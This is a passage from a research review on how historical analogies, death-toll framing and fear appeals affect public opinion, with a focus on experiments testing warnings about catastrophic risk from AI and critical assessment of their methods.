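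In a follow-up, 76 students each read one of four short histories of the war before making the match. All four were accurate but had different emphases. After a history that stressed Roosevelt and American supplies, 11 students matched Bush and his country with Roosevelt and the wartime United States, and one chose Churchill and Britain. After a history that stressed Churchill and the British, 2 chose Roosevelt and the United States, and 11 chose Churchill and Britain. A speaker can therefore strongly influence which comparison people make without saying anything false.

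Neither experiment tested whether the comparison made students favour the war. The best-known work on how comparisons affect actual decisions is *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's study of the American decision in 1965 to send troops to Vietnam. He argues that leaders use past events to work out what kind of problem they face, how much is at stake and what to do. He says they also use them to judge whether an option would succeed, whether it is right and how dangerous it is.

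Khong thinks the comparison with the Korean War influenced President Lyndon Johnson's advisers more than any other. They took from it that the United States should resist a communist attack from the north but avoid provoking China, which had sent troops into Korea. This would explain why Johnson escalated in Vietnam but rejected the most aggressive plans. A sceptic could object that leaders decide first and then pick a comparison to sell the decision. Khong answers that the advisers used the same comparisons in private. That is a good answer, though the advisers still had to persuade one another.

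### Calling a massacre genocide

In 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, called the killings in Darfur genocide. A United Nations report the following January found crimes against humanity but not enough evidence of genocide. People on both sides assumed the word "genocide" would decide whether Americans supported intervention.

OpenGlobalRights' *Naming crimes* describes an experiment that tested that assumption. Researchers gave 300 Americans one of two versions of an invented news story about the Democratic Republic of Congo. In both, the government had killed 20,000 civilians in three months after a rebel attack, and the Red Cross feared hundreds of thousands more deaths. The only difference was whether an American spokesperson and the head of the United Nations called the government's actions genocide or the deliberate killing of civilians.

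Reading the word "genocide" raised the share of respondents who thought the violence should "definitely" be called genocide from 26 to 41 percent. Respondents who read the word were also slightly more likely to call the perpetrators evil and the victims innocent, and to support intervention, but none of these differences was statistically significant or larger than 0.3 points on a six-point scale. A version that likened the killings to the Holocaust did not significantly change support for intervention or moral judgments either.

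With about 150 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of half a point but could easily have missed a quarter of a point. The label also had little room to change opinions. After reading about the deliberate killing of 20,000 people, 77 percent of the control group already thought the violence should probably or definitely be called genocide. A label may add little to a story that already contains the facts behind it. Warnings about AI catastrophe have no comparable facts to report, because the deaths have not happened. A comparison might therefore influence readers more in an AI warning, or readers might reject it because nothing in the news supports it.

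Verasight's *Nearly eight-in-ten Americans say the U.S. should act against genocide* (2025) reports that 79 percent of Americans say their country has an obligation to act against an ongoing genocide, although only 28 percent would use all necessary means. But persuading people to call a conflict genocide may not make them want to intervene. In the Congo experiment, more people became certain of the label, but support for intervention hardly moved. People who endorse a duty in general may still weigh the drawbacks of intervening in a particular war.

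### Offence and the speaker's credibility

The questions in the Congo experiment were about the conflict, so the answers don't show whether strong language made the speakers less credible. A speaker who mentions the Nazis seems to run a greater risk of losing credibility. Godwin's law, an internet adage from 1990, holds that the longer an online argument goes on, the more likely a comparison with Hitler becomes. By custom in many forums, the person who makes the comparison loses the argument. *Does invoking Hitler work as a rhetorical strategy?* (2018), a blog post, expresses the usual contempt for people who make such comparisons, calling them lazy and ignorant and objecting that they trivialise the Holocaust.

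The same post quotes a study by Justin Murphy with a less damning result, that comparing a current policy to Hitler's may not reduce support for the policy. But Murphy did not record his participants' politics, and he noted earlier research suggesting that such comparisons might make conservatives support Donald Trump more and people on the left support him less. If both reactions occurred, they could have cancelled out in the average. The finding is therefore weak evidence that Hitler comparisons are harmless, and no evidence that they persuade.

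Some comparisons cause offence. Faunalytics' *Who's Harming Whom?* describes "Holocaust on Your Plate", a travelling campaign of 2003 and 2004 in which People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) paired pictures of factory farms with pictures of Nazi atrocities. PETA quoted Jewish scholars who had drawn the same parallel, but there was still an outcry, and its president apologised in 2005 for the pain the campaign had caused. A single campaign can't show how common such reactions are, or whether offended people also changed their minds about farming.

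People can also end up arguing about the comparison itself. In *An American Führer?*, Rosenfeld (2019) describes how commentators split over whether comparisons with Nazi Germany helped to explain Trump's rise. The researchers who ran the Congo experiment concluded that debates about the word "genocide" are likely to distract from whether and how to stop the killing. An advocate who mentions Hiroshima when warning about AI might spend the rest of an interview defending the comparison instead of explaining the danger.

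People may also object that a comparison makes a danger seem too small. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, comparing an unfamiliar risk to a familiar one can backfire if it seems to trivialise people's concerns, and whether people accept the comparison depends on how much they trust its source.

### Measuring a pandemic against something else

Leaders often made comparisons during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* reports that President Emmanuel Macron told the French six times in one address that they were at war. Trump called himself a wartime president, but he also compared the death toll with car accidents, seasonal flu and worst-case forecasts, all of which could make it look smaller.

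In *How Bad is it?*, Moniz (2020) tested the effect of comparing the COVID-19 death toll with a worst-case forecast. The study surveyed 1,615 Republicans in June 2020, just after American deaths passed 100,000. Some read Trump's statement that more than 1.5 million people could have died if he had responded differently. They rated the death toll about as serious a problem as people who had read only that it had passed 100,000. A third group read Trump calling the deaths "a terrible thing", which made no clear difference either. The comparison with 1.5 million may have slightly improved ratings of Trump's performance, by 3.6 points out of 100, but the result did not meet the strict statistical threshold Moniz had set to account for testing several hypotheses at once.

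Another group read Trump's comparison together with a news report that the White House had disbanded its pandemic task force in 2018. These Republicans rated Trump's performance 4.7 points higher and the death toll 7.4 points less serious than the control group did, although Moniz had expected the report to hurt Trump. They seem to have defended him by playing down the problem. Moniz thinks most Republicans had made up their minds by June, which would also explain why the comparison alone had so little effect.

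*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* tested a comparison with an ordinary disease. About 900 people saw their estimated risk from Covid-19, and some also saw the risk from seasonal flu. Both groups were much more concerned about catching Covid-19 than flu, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

None of these studies compared pandemic deaths with deaths in a war, so they provide little evidence on whether a grave historical comparison makes a danger seem more serious. *Of Pandemics and Zombies* suggests that comparing a new disease to other serious illnesses could encourage people to take precautions, but it recommends that officials test each comparison first. It cites campaigns that tried to reduce stigma by presenting mental disorders as similar to physical illnesses. Research suggests that this approach does not reduce stigma and can increase it for some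 disorders.

### AI as the new atomic bomb

The most common historical comparison in work on governing AI is with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on this comparison and found that researchers usually justify it by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, can do great good or great harm, and matter to national power. Many also argue that nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that could cause a global catastrophe.

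Critics of the nuclear comparison point to several differences. A nuclear weapon has one purpose, whereas people use AI throughout the economy, so most scholars reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole. Companies lead in AI, while states controlled nuclear technology from the start. Inspectors can monitor uranium, but software changes quickly and is much harder to track. Some researchers propose monitoring the specialised chips that AI needs instead, but these are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Once someone releases a trained AI model, others can use it without the resources that went into making it, which has no direct nuclear parallel.

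The most awkward difference for a public warning is that Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe of that kind. A speaker who compares the two is therefore asking the audience to accept the point in dispute.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences, because researchers can learn from where it fails. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. Researchers conclude from this that rivals are unlikely to accept AI rules that lock in one country's lead. Hatz also thinks the history of such plans makes it easier to discuss bold proposals for AI, since serious people once considered giving up national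 control of the world's most powerful weapon.

This defence of the comparison is convincing for researchers, who can spend a whole paper working out which parts fit. Someone who reads "AI risk on scale with nuclear war" in a headline gets the similarity without the exceptions. The nuclear comparison also leaves the remedy unclear, whereas the one between Saddam and Hitler pointed plainly to war. Someone convinced that AI is like the bomb could want her government to ban it or to build it first. Proposals in Hatz's review include an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, but also a government effort, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build advanced AI. Another proposal adapts nuclear deterrence, with rival states threatening to attack each other's AI infrastructure if one tries to dominate.

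The comparison also relies on a horror of nuclear weapons that not everyone feels. In Slovic's largest experiment on nuclear strikes, more than a quarter of the American participants preferred a nuclear strike to a ground war.

Historical comparisons can also make an AI catastrophe sound smaller than the speaker intends. The Hiroshima bomb had killed about 140,000 people by the end of 1945, so a billion deaths would equal roughly 7,000 Hiroshimas. The World Health Organization estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, or about one for every 500 people in the world. Someone who hears "a risk like pandemics" and thinks of Covid-19 will picture a death toll about 500 times smaller than extinction, which may be easier to believe but is not what a speaker who fears extinction means.

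### "It's not nuclear war bad"

The 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) named both pandemics and nuclear war, and some Americans objected to those comparisons. In a survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. For its follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the organisation recruited 1,101 new respondents online, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes. An explanation could fit more than one theme.

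| Theme | Percentage of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36 |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6 |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8 |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5 |
| Fears about AI are science fiction | 2.9 |

Many of those who thought other problems mattered more rejected the comparison directly. One called it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war", and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up problems the statement had not mentioned, especially climate change. Among respondents younger than the median age, 43 percent said other problems mattered more, compared with 28 percent of older respondents. The researchers found this pattern while exploring the data and recommend checking it in a larger sample.

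The 36 percent in the table are a share of those who disagreed, or about one in nine of everyone surveyed, and many of them did not mention nuclear war or pandemics. The table therefore does not show that the comparison turned a third of the audience against the message. The sample was not representative of the country, so these figures are a better guide to the kinds of objection people have than to how common each one is.

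Respondents may also have interpreted the statement differently. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people thought it ranked AI equally with pandemics and nuclear war, others thought it put AI in roughly the same class, and others thought it only included AI among the risks that governments should work on. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but less dangerous than nuclear war would reject the statement on the first reading and could accept it on the last. One respondent who disagreed with the statement still wrote that AI "does need to be controlled, like nuclear weapons".

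Rethink Priorities is therefore careful about inferring a backlash. The comparison might have annoyed people or seemed implausible, but they might equally have rejected the ranking and stayed as worried about AI as before. People's explanations are also an imperfect guide to their motives, since they may have disliked the statement for some other reason and then looked for an argument. Because everyone read the same wording, the survey can't show how many would have agreed with a version without the comparison.

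Random assignment could answer that question, and Rethink Priorities proposes experiments of this kind. Half of the respondents could read the full statement and half a version that stops after the words "global priority". The researchers would need to ask people whether they agree with the statement, how worried they are about AI, and whether they would support a safety law. If the full version won less agreement but produced just as much worry and support for the law, the comparison would be reducing only people's willingness to sign.

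## Whether catastrophe messages raise concern about AI

Several teams have randomly assigned people to read different messages about AI and then compared their views. Warnings generally made people see AI as more dangerous, usually by a modest amount. But the warnings ranged from headlines about human extinction to a story about one deepfake victim, so not all of these studies are about catastrophe messages.

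### Headlines about human extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with the opening lines of its article. A second group saw headlines about harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, a third saw headlines about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing style.

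In the first experiment, with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, with 4,800 Americans that June, the increase was 0.25 points. Both results remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses, of which the researchers had preregistered 69. When participants in the third experiment answered the same question on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, a smaller share of the scale, and was not significant after the correction.

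Hoes and Gilardi describe this as increased concern, but they asked how likely people thought it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, not how worried people were. Someone can become surer that AI is capable of ending humanity without expecting it to happen. After the first experiment, the researchers saw that the question mixed several things together, and they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The effect they describe as consistent is still the effect on answers to the original question.

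Participants in the third experiment also rated existential harms as less likely than present harms, but they rated the impact of the two, if they occurred, as about equal. Hoes and Gilardi see this as a sign that people keep a balanced view. Equal impact ratings seem hard to call balanced, since the existential harms include threats to humanity's survival and the present harms include job losses and misinformation. The result resembles the weak responses to the size of a harm in research on psychic numbing, and here too the limited answer scale may be partly responsible.

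### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

The experiments were a response to a complaint that became common in 2023. That year a *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords similarly said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. *Attention on existential risk from AI* describes the opposing view, that people can worry about both.

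If the complaint is right about ordinary readers, those who saw the extinction headlines should have taken present harms less seriously than the control group did. The table shows how much the two groups' ratings of those harms differed.

| Question about present harms | Experiment | Difference | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
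| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | No |

Six of the seven differences go against the distraction claim, although most are small enough to be chance. The seventh supports it. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, perhaps because a biased hiring tool seems minor compared with extinction. But the third experiment's averages should be more reliable, because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one picked at random. Its results are consistent with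 a fall of at most about 0.2 points out of ten.

The paper's title therefore claims slightly more than its data support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is less careful, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

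Many critics also worried about effects on institutions, which a survey of the public can't test. A newspaper has one front page and a ministry has a limited number of staff, so attention to extinction could displace other issues there even if readers can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. Finding that out would require different data, such as how a regulator divided its staff before and after the warnings of 2023.

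### A frightening article and a hopeful one

A master's student at Oxford ran a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans to test whether the tone of a warning matters. The student wrote three articles, each explaining that future AI systems might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. The fear version described only the dangers, the hope version emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. A control group received no article.

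The fear article raised the perceived risk of extinction most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, 9 percent of the fear article's readers gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the control group to give it the lowest rating.

Readers also found the fear article less credible than the others. In the student's analysis, fear raised perceived risk, but the loss of credibility partly offset that increase. With an even more frightening article, the loss of credibility might outweigh the effect of fear, but the experiment didn't test this.

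The results for policy were different. The student asked whether people would support a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. Support was highest among those who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance, so they don't show that hope wins more support for regulation than fear. People who felt more afraid tended to support regulation more, as did people who thought regulation would work. Research on fear appeals in other fields has long connected fear with the belief that a response will work.

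The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause, perhaps because good news about safety research made it seem unnecessary. Both the fear and hope articles slightly increased people's intention to read more about the risks and talk about them.

The student urged caution about all of this, and admitted testing too many things without firm hypotheses and struggling to choose among statistical methods. The study also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The account of how fear and credibility work is even less certain, because the study randomly assigned which article people read but couldn't assign how they felt about it. Someone who already worried about AI would probably feel more afraid while reading and also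 rate the risk higher, even if the fear didn't affect the rating.

### Jobs, schools and surveillance

A message about AI can change people's views without dwelling on extinction. In May 2024 a team at Georgia State University gave some Americans a 405-word mock news article about the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. It warned, for example, that students might no longer learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. Another group read an article of similar length about AI's benefits in the same areas, and a control group read only a short definition of AI. The analysis covered about 3,000 people.

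The article about risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on these parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the article about benefits raised them. It also moved people 0.67 points towards the view that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The paper gives the same figures for support for developing AI, which may be a copying error. Support for federal regulation rose by only 0.21 points. A large change in how people see a technology may therefore produce a much smaller change in what they want the government to do, although support for regulation may also have started high.

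The warning also made readers 0.22 points less inclined to think that science can overcome almost any problem, and more inclined to think that it replaces old problems with new ones. Advocates may not want this side effect. Doubting what science can solve isn't the same as distrusting scientists, but warnings about AI rely heavily on scientists' authority, so it would be useful to know whether repeated warnings weaken that authority.

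The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an assigned article. The control group had no article to read, so impatient people may have remained in that group but not in the others. This may have undone the similarity between groups that random assignment is meant to create.

The Georgia State team contrasted its results with an earlier experiment that used a single sentence, sometimes with pictures, warning that AI brings many dangers, will disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55 percent supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no message. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different samples and questions. Still, 400 words about schools and jobs seem to have had a larger effect than a short mention of the end of humanity, which the team attributes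 to the extra detail. A bare statement that AI could kill everyone may be too short to change many minds.

### One victim of AI, or statistics

The charity experiments did not show whether a story about one victim would work better than statistics when the subject is AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a direct test that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. Ward and her colleagues wrote short stories about AI harms, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scope of the problem. The 1,794 participants in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one version and rated their concern about AI risks before and after.

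Concern rose after every story, and rose more after the stories about individuals. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.06 points on the concern scale, or at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. The failed replication of the Rokia experiment did not rule out an effect of about that size in charity appeals, so the two results are compatible.

Ward and her colleagues think the individual stories worked because they were more vivid. According to the text of their summary, participants found those stories more vivid, but according to a chart caption, they found them less vivid. The caption is almost certainly a mistake. The reported coefficients show that switching from an individual to statistics reduced concern, and that vividness accounted for about two-thirds of the reduction. If the caption were right, greater vividness would have to make people less concerned,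 which is implausible and would contradict the advice in the title.

The study also measured whether people felt the risk was controllable, and this explained none of the difference. But the evidence for vividness has the same weakness as the Oxford evidence for fear. The researchers assigned the stories and only measured how vivid people found them, so some other quality of the stories could have affected both vividness and concern.

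A bigger difficulty for advocates warning about extinction is that most of the stories were about much smaller harms, such as a false facial recognition match that ruins someone's life. The statistical versions described the scope of such problems, so the experiment did not compare one death with billions. The story closest to a catastrophe was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and the researchers found that its individual-victim version was the most compelling of all. That story was set in an imagined future, while the others came from news reports. This hints that a hypothetical harm can be vivid too, though one story is weak evidence.

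Ward and her colleagues acknowledge that existential risks are hard to present in this way, because the victims could number in the billions and none of them has been harmed yet. They also decline to say whether more concern is good, and suggest that the television series *Chernobyl* may have made people too worried about nuclear power. One reader of their results argued that raising concern is a useful goal only if people also learn something true about the danger. A vivid story about a nerve agent could fail that test if it left readers thinking that chemical weapons are the main risk from AI.

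### Asking the same people twice

Other studies compare people's answers to the same questions before and after a message, without a randomly assigned control group. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each, using news articles and videos about AI and human extinction. The observatory campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers. On average, the American and Dutch participants put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century at 13.5 percent beforehand and 20.3 percent afterwards. Videos raised the estimates more than articles did.

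The observatory also asked people twice to list and rank three events that could cause human extinction. It counted people as more aware if they ranked AI higher the second time or mentioned it for the first time, and 40 percent did. But people who have just watched a video about AI ending humanity would probably list AI even if the video hadn't persuaded them. They may also guess that the researchers hope to see it there.

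The counting rule adds to the problem because it treats a fall in AI's ranking as no change. Suppose 100 people answer the question twice with no message in between, and 15 happen to rank AI higher the second time while 15 rank it lower. The rule would record greater awareness in 15 percent, although on average nothing had changed. A control group would have shown how much of the 40 percent came from this kind of random movement. The average estimates are more informative because rises and falls cancel out, but participants' guesses about what the researchers want can affect these estimates too.

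In April 2023 the observatory tested seven more news items, again with 50 Americans for each, and this time added a question about concern. It reported the results in *AI x-risk in the news*.

| News item | Rise in estimated chance of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time*, by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* | about 8 | 1.5 |
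| Fox News, video | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 4 | 0.9 |
| *Time*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | about 4 | 1.3 |

The two columns rank the items differently. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which predicted that everyone on Earth would die, raised estimates of the probability far more than the other *Time* article, but the two raised concern equally. The Fox News video ranked high on probability but last on concern. With 50 people per item, some of these gaps are surely noise. Still, a message can change how likely people think a catastrophe is without a matching change in how much they worry about it.

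The observatory suggests that trusted news sources have more influence, since more than 80 percent of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *Time* and *The Economist*, compared with about 58 percent for Fox News. Trust may matter, but the items also differed in length, content and the people they featured, and seven items are too few to separate these influences. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same article under different outlets' names.

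Another weakness is that the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. A reader commenting on *Paper Summary* warned that Prolific's users are more liberal and better educated than the public, with 74 percent having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi used Prolific too, but they balanced their samples for ideology and gender.

Wilson reports even weaker evidence from a pilot study with no comparison group. In that study, 52 percent of people became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence.

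### Newcomers at the Harvard talk

The survey that Kestin and Soares ran in March 2026 has the same basic design, with a much longer message. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate of the risk rose by about 6 percentage points. Most of them, 54, gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer the second time and 6 gave a lower one. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and moving from one middle range to the next counted as 20 points. The average rose because about a third of the 89 moved up, often by a single range.

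How far people moved depended on how much they said they had known before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance. The larger rise among newcomers is better supported. An obvious explanation is that people who already know an argument learn less from hearing it again. The groups had similar estimates before the event, so newcomers left with higher estimates than people who had thought about the subject longer. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to follow the counterarguments. If so, some of the newcomers' rise might fade as they learn more.

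However, Kestin and Soares measured familiarity only after the event, which is a flaw. Someone who had just heard several persuasive new arguments might decide she had known only "a little" before, while someone who had heard nothing new might say "a great deal". That would produce the same pattern even if prior knowledge had no effect. Asking beforehand would have avoided this problem.

Self-selection limits who the result applies to, because people who give up an evening to hear that AI may kill everyone are probably easier to persuade than people who come across the same claim on television. Self-selection alone doesn't explain why their answers rose, since the same people answered both times. The cause of the rise is uncertain because the study had no control group.

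Dropouts add to the doubt, because forty attendees completed only the first survey, and anyone the talk annoyed or bored would have had good reason to leave before the second. A simple improvement would be to survey a random half of the audience before the talk and the other half after it. Nobody would then answer the same question twice, though the pressure to agree with the speaker would remain.

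### Studies that change the death toll

None of these studies varied only the number of deaths in a warning about AI. Hoes and Gilardi changed the theme of the headlines, the Oxford experiment changed the tone, and the Georgia State experiment compared risks with benefits. Ward's study comes closest, but its versions differed both in whether they had a central character and in whether they gave statistics, and none of the statistics concerned the end of humanity. The before-and-after surveys used whatever figures the journalists or speakers had chosen.

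There appears to be no published experiment on AI that isolates the effect of the death toll. Trippenbach and colleagues compared themes. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial with 3,467 people in March 2026 that compared types of harm. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts, including an essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. The texts differed in author, argument and style all at once.

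Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could write one paragraph about an epidemic caused by an AI-designed virus and randomly assign people to versions in which it kills a million people, a billion people or everyone. They would need to state the same probability in each version and ask how believable it was. If the difference between a million and a billion is as small as the difference between Ward's two kinds of story, about a tenth of a standard deviation, detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,600 people per version, or about 4,800 in total.

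## Fear, disbelief and the sense that something can be done

A warning can make people more worried about AI without getting them to act. Whether they act may depend on their other beliefs, especially whether they think anything would help. Researchers have studied this for decades using fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to avert it. Most of this work is about health, and the largest recent experiments are about climate change.

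### Judging the threat, then the remedy

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, one of the most widely used accounts of fear appeals. According to the model, someone who hears a warning first judges how bad the danger would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she then judges the proposed remedy. She needs to believe that the action would reduce the danger (response efficacy) and that she can carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker may be certain that quitting prevents cancer but doubt that he can quit.

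The model predicts that people act against the danger when both beliefs are strong. When the beliefs are weak, people try to get rid of the fear instead. They may avoid the subject, decide that the danger is exaggerated, or get angry with the person who raised it.

Suppose a woman hears only that "everyone will die" if companies build superintelligence. The threat is extreme and includes her, but she hasn't been told anything she can do about it. If she believes it, the model predicts she will probably try to manage her fear. Now suppose the speaker adds that governments could prevent this by agreeing to limit the most powerful AI systems, and that she can help by writing to her representative, which takes five minutes. The danger is the same, but she has a reason to think it is avoidable and a task she can do.

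She may still not write the letter, because she could believe that an agreement would work but that one more letter would do nothing to bring it about. Health messages mostly avoid this problem. A person who gets a tetanus vaccine is protected whatever anyone else does, and a doctor can truthfully say that the vaccine works. Nobody has comparable evidence that an AI treaty would work. An advocate who promises success might persuade more people to act but leave them with a less accurate understanding.

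The model also makes disbelief hard to interpret. A man who says that AI will not kill everyone may be pushing away his fear, or he may have considered the claim calmly and found it implausible. Offering him a remedy might help in the first case, but in the second he needs evidence about the danger.

### What fear appeals achieve on average

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people and compared those who received a fear appeal with those who received a milder message or none. Fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received a fear appeal was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group.

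Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something effective. They identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired on average, although some researchers had predicted that messages without such a statement would. They also found no support for an old theory that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones.

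This seems to conflict with an earlier review by Witte and Mike Allen, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which found that people were most defensive when a message combined strong fear with little assurance that they could respond. But both results can be true, because a message can make some people defensive and still persuade more people than it puts off. Single experiments sometimes find that a message backfires. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to show the risks of not vaccinating, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

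It is less certain that fear itself persuades people, since only 71 of the 248 studies measured how afraid people were. The others showed only that frightening messages work. A message about lung cancer also contains information, and a reader could act on it without feeling much fear.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined what a fear appeal should say about the remedy. It pooled 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes.

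| What the fear appeal said about the remedy | Comparisons | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 0.18 |
| It may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
| It is easy, or here is how to do it | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing about how easy it is | 104 | 0.31 |
| It is difficult | 10 | 0.09 |

Messages that said the remedy works had about twice the effect of messages that left this out. Telling people the remedy was easy made no clear difference. This suggests AI campaigners should spend less time explaining how quick a petition is to sign and more explaining what it could change.

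But the table compares different studies, so messages that say a remedy works may differ from the rest in other ways. A better test would randomly assign people to versions of the same message with and without that assurance. Only 15 of the 84 papers did something like this, and most of them added both kinds of assurance at once. The row for remedies that may not work also fits the theory poorly. Those messages should have done worst, but they did about as well as messages that didn't address whether a remedy works.

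A bigger problem with applying these averages to AI is that 80 percent of the messages were about health. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, and those about vaccines, other diseases and weight averaged 0.52. Those about environmental and social concerns, the category closest to AI, averaged only 0.06. That figure comes from just 11 comparisons, but the difference makes sense, because one person can do a lot about her own risk of cancer and very little about a danger to the whole world.

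Studies of fear appeals also often measure intentions rather than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got vaccinated.

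### Dire climate messages and belief in a just world

In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed a different reason why people reject frightening messages. Many people believe that others tend to get what they deserve. A catastrophe that harms innocent people threatens this belief, and people can protect the belief by denying that the catastrophe is coming. A warning that everyone will die would seem to threaten it as much as any message could, because it means that every child will die.

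The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes two experiments. In one, 97 Berkeley students answered questions about their belief in a just world and their scepticism about global warming, then read a news article. The articles opened with similar scientific facts, but half ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions. Students who read the apocalyptic ending became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Those who read about solutions became more open to the evidence.

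In the other experiment, 45 volunteers unscrambled sentences. Half of them got sentences about justice prevailing, which was meant to strengthen their belief in a just world. Everyone then watched a video of children in danger from global warming. Those given the sentences about justice were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

These results don't show that apocalyptic language backfires by itself. The two newspaper endings differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered a solution, so the missing solution may have caused the backfire. Everyone in the video experiment saw the same frightening message, so that experiment tested the effect of the sentences, not of the message. Both samples were also tiny.

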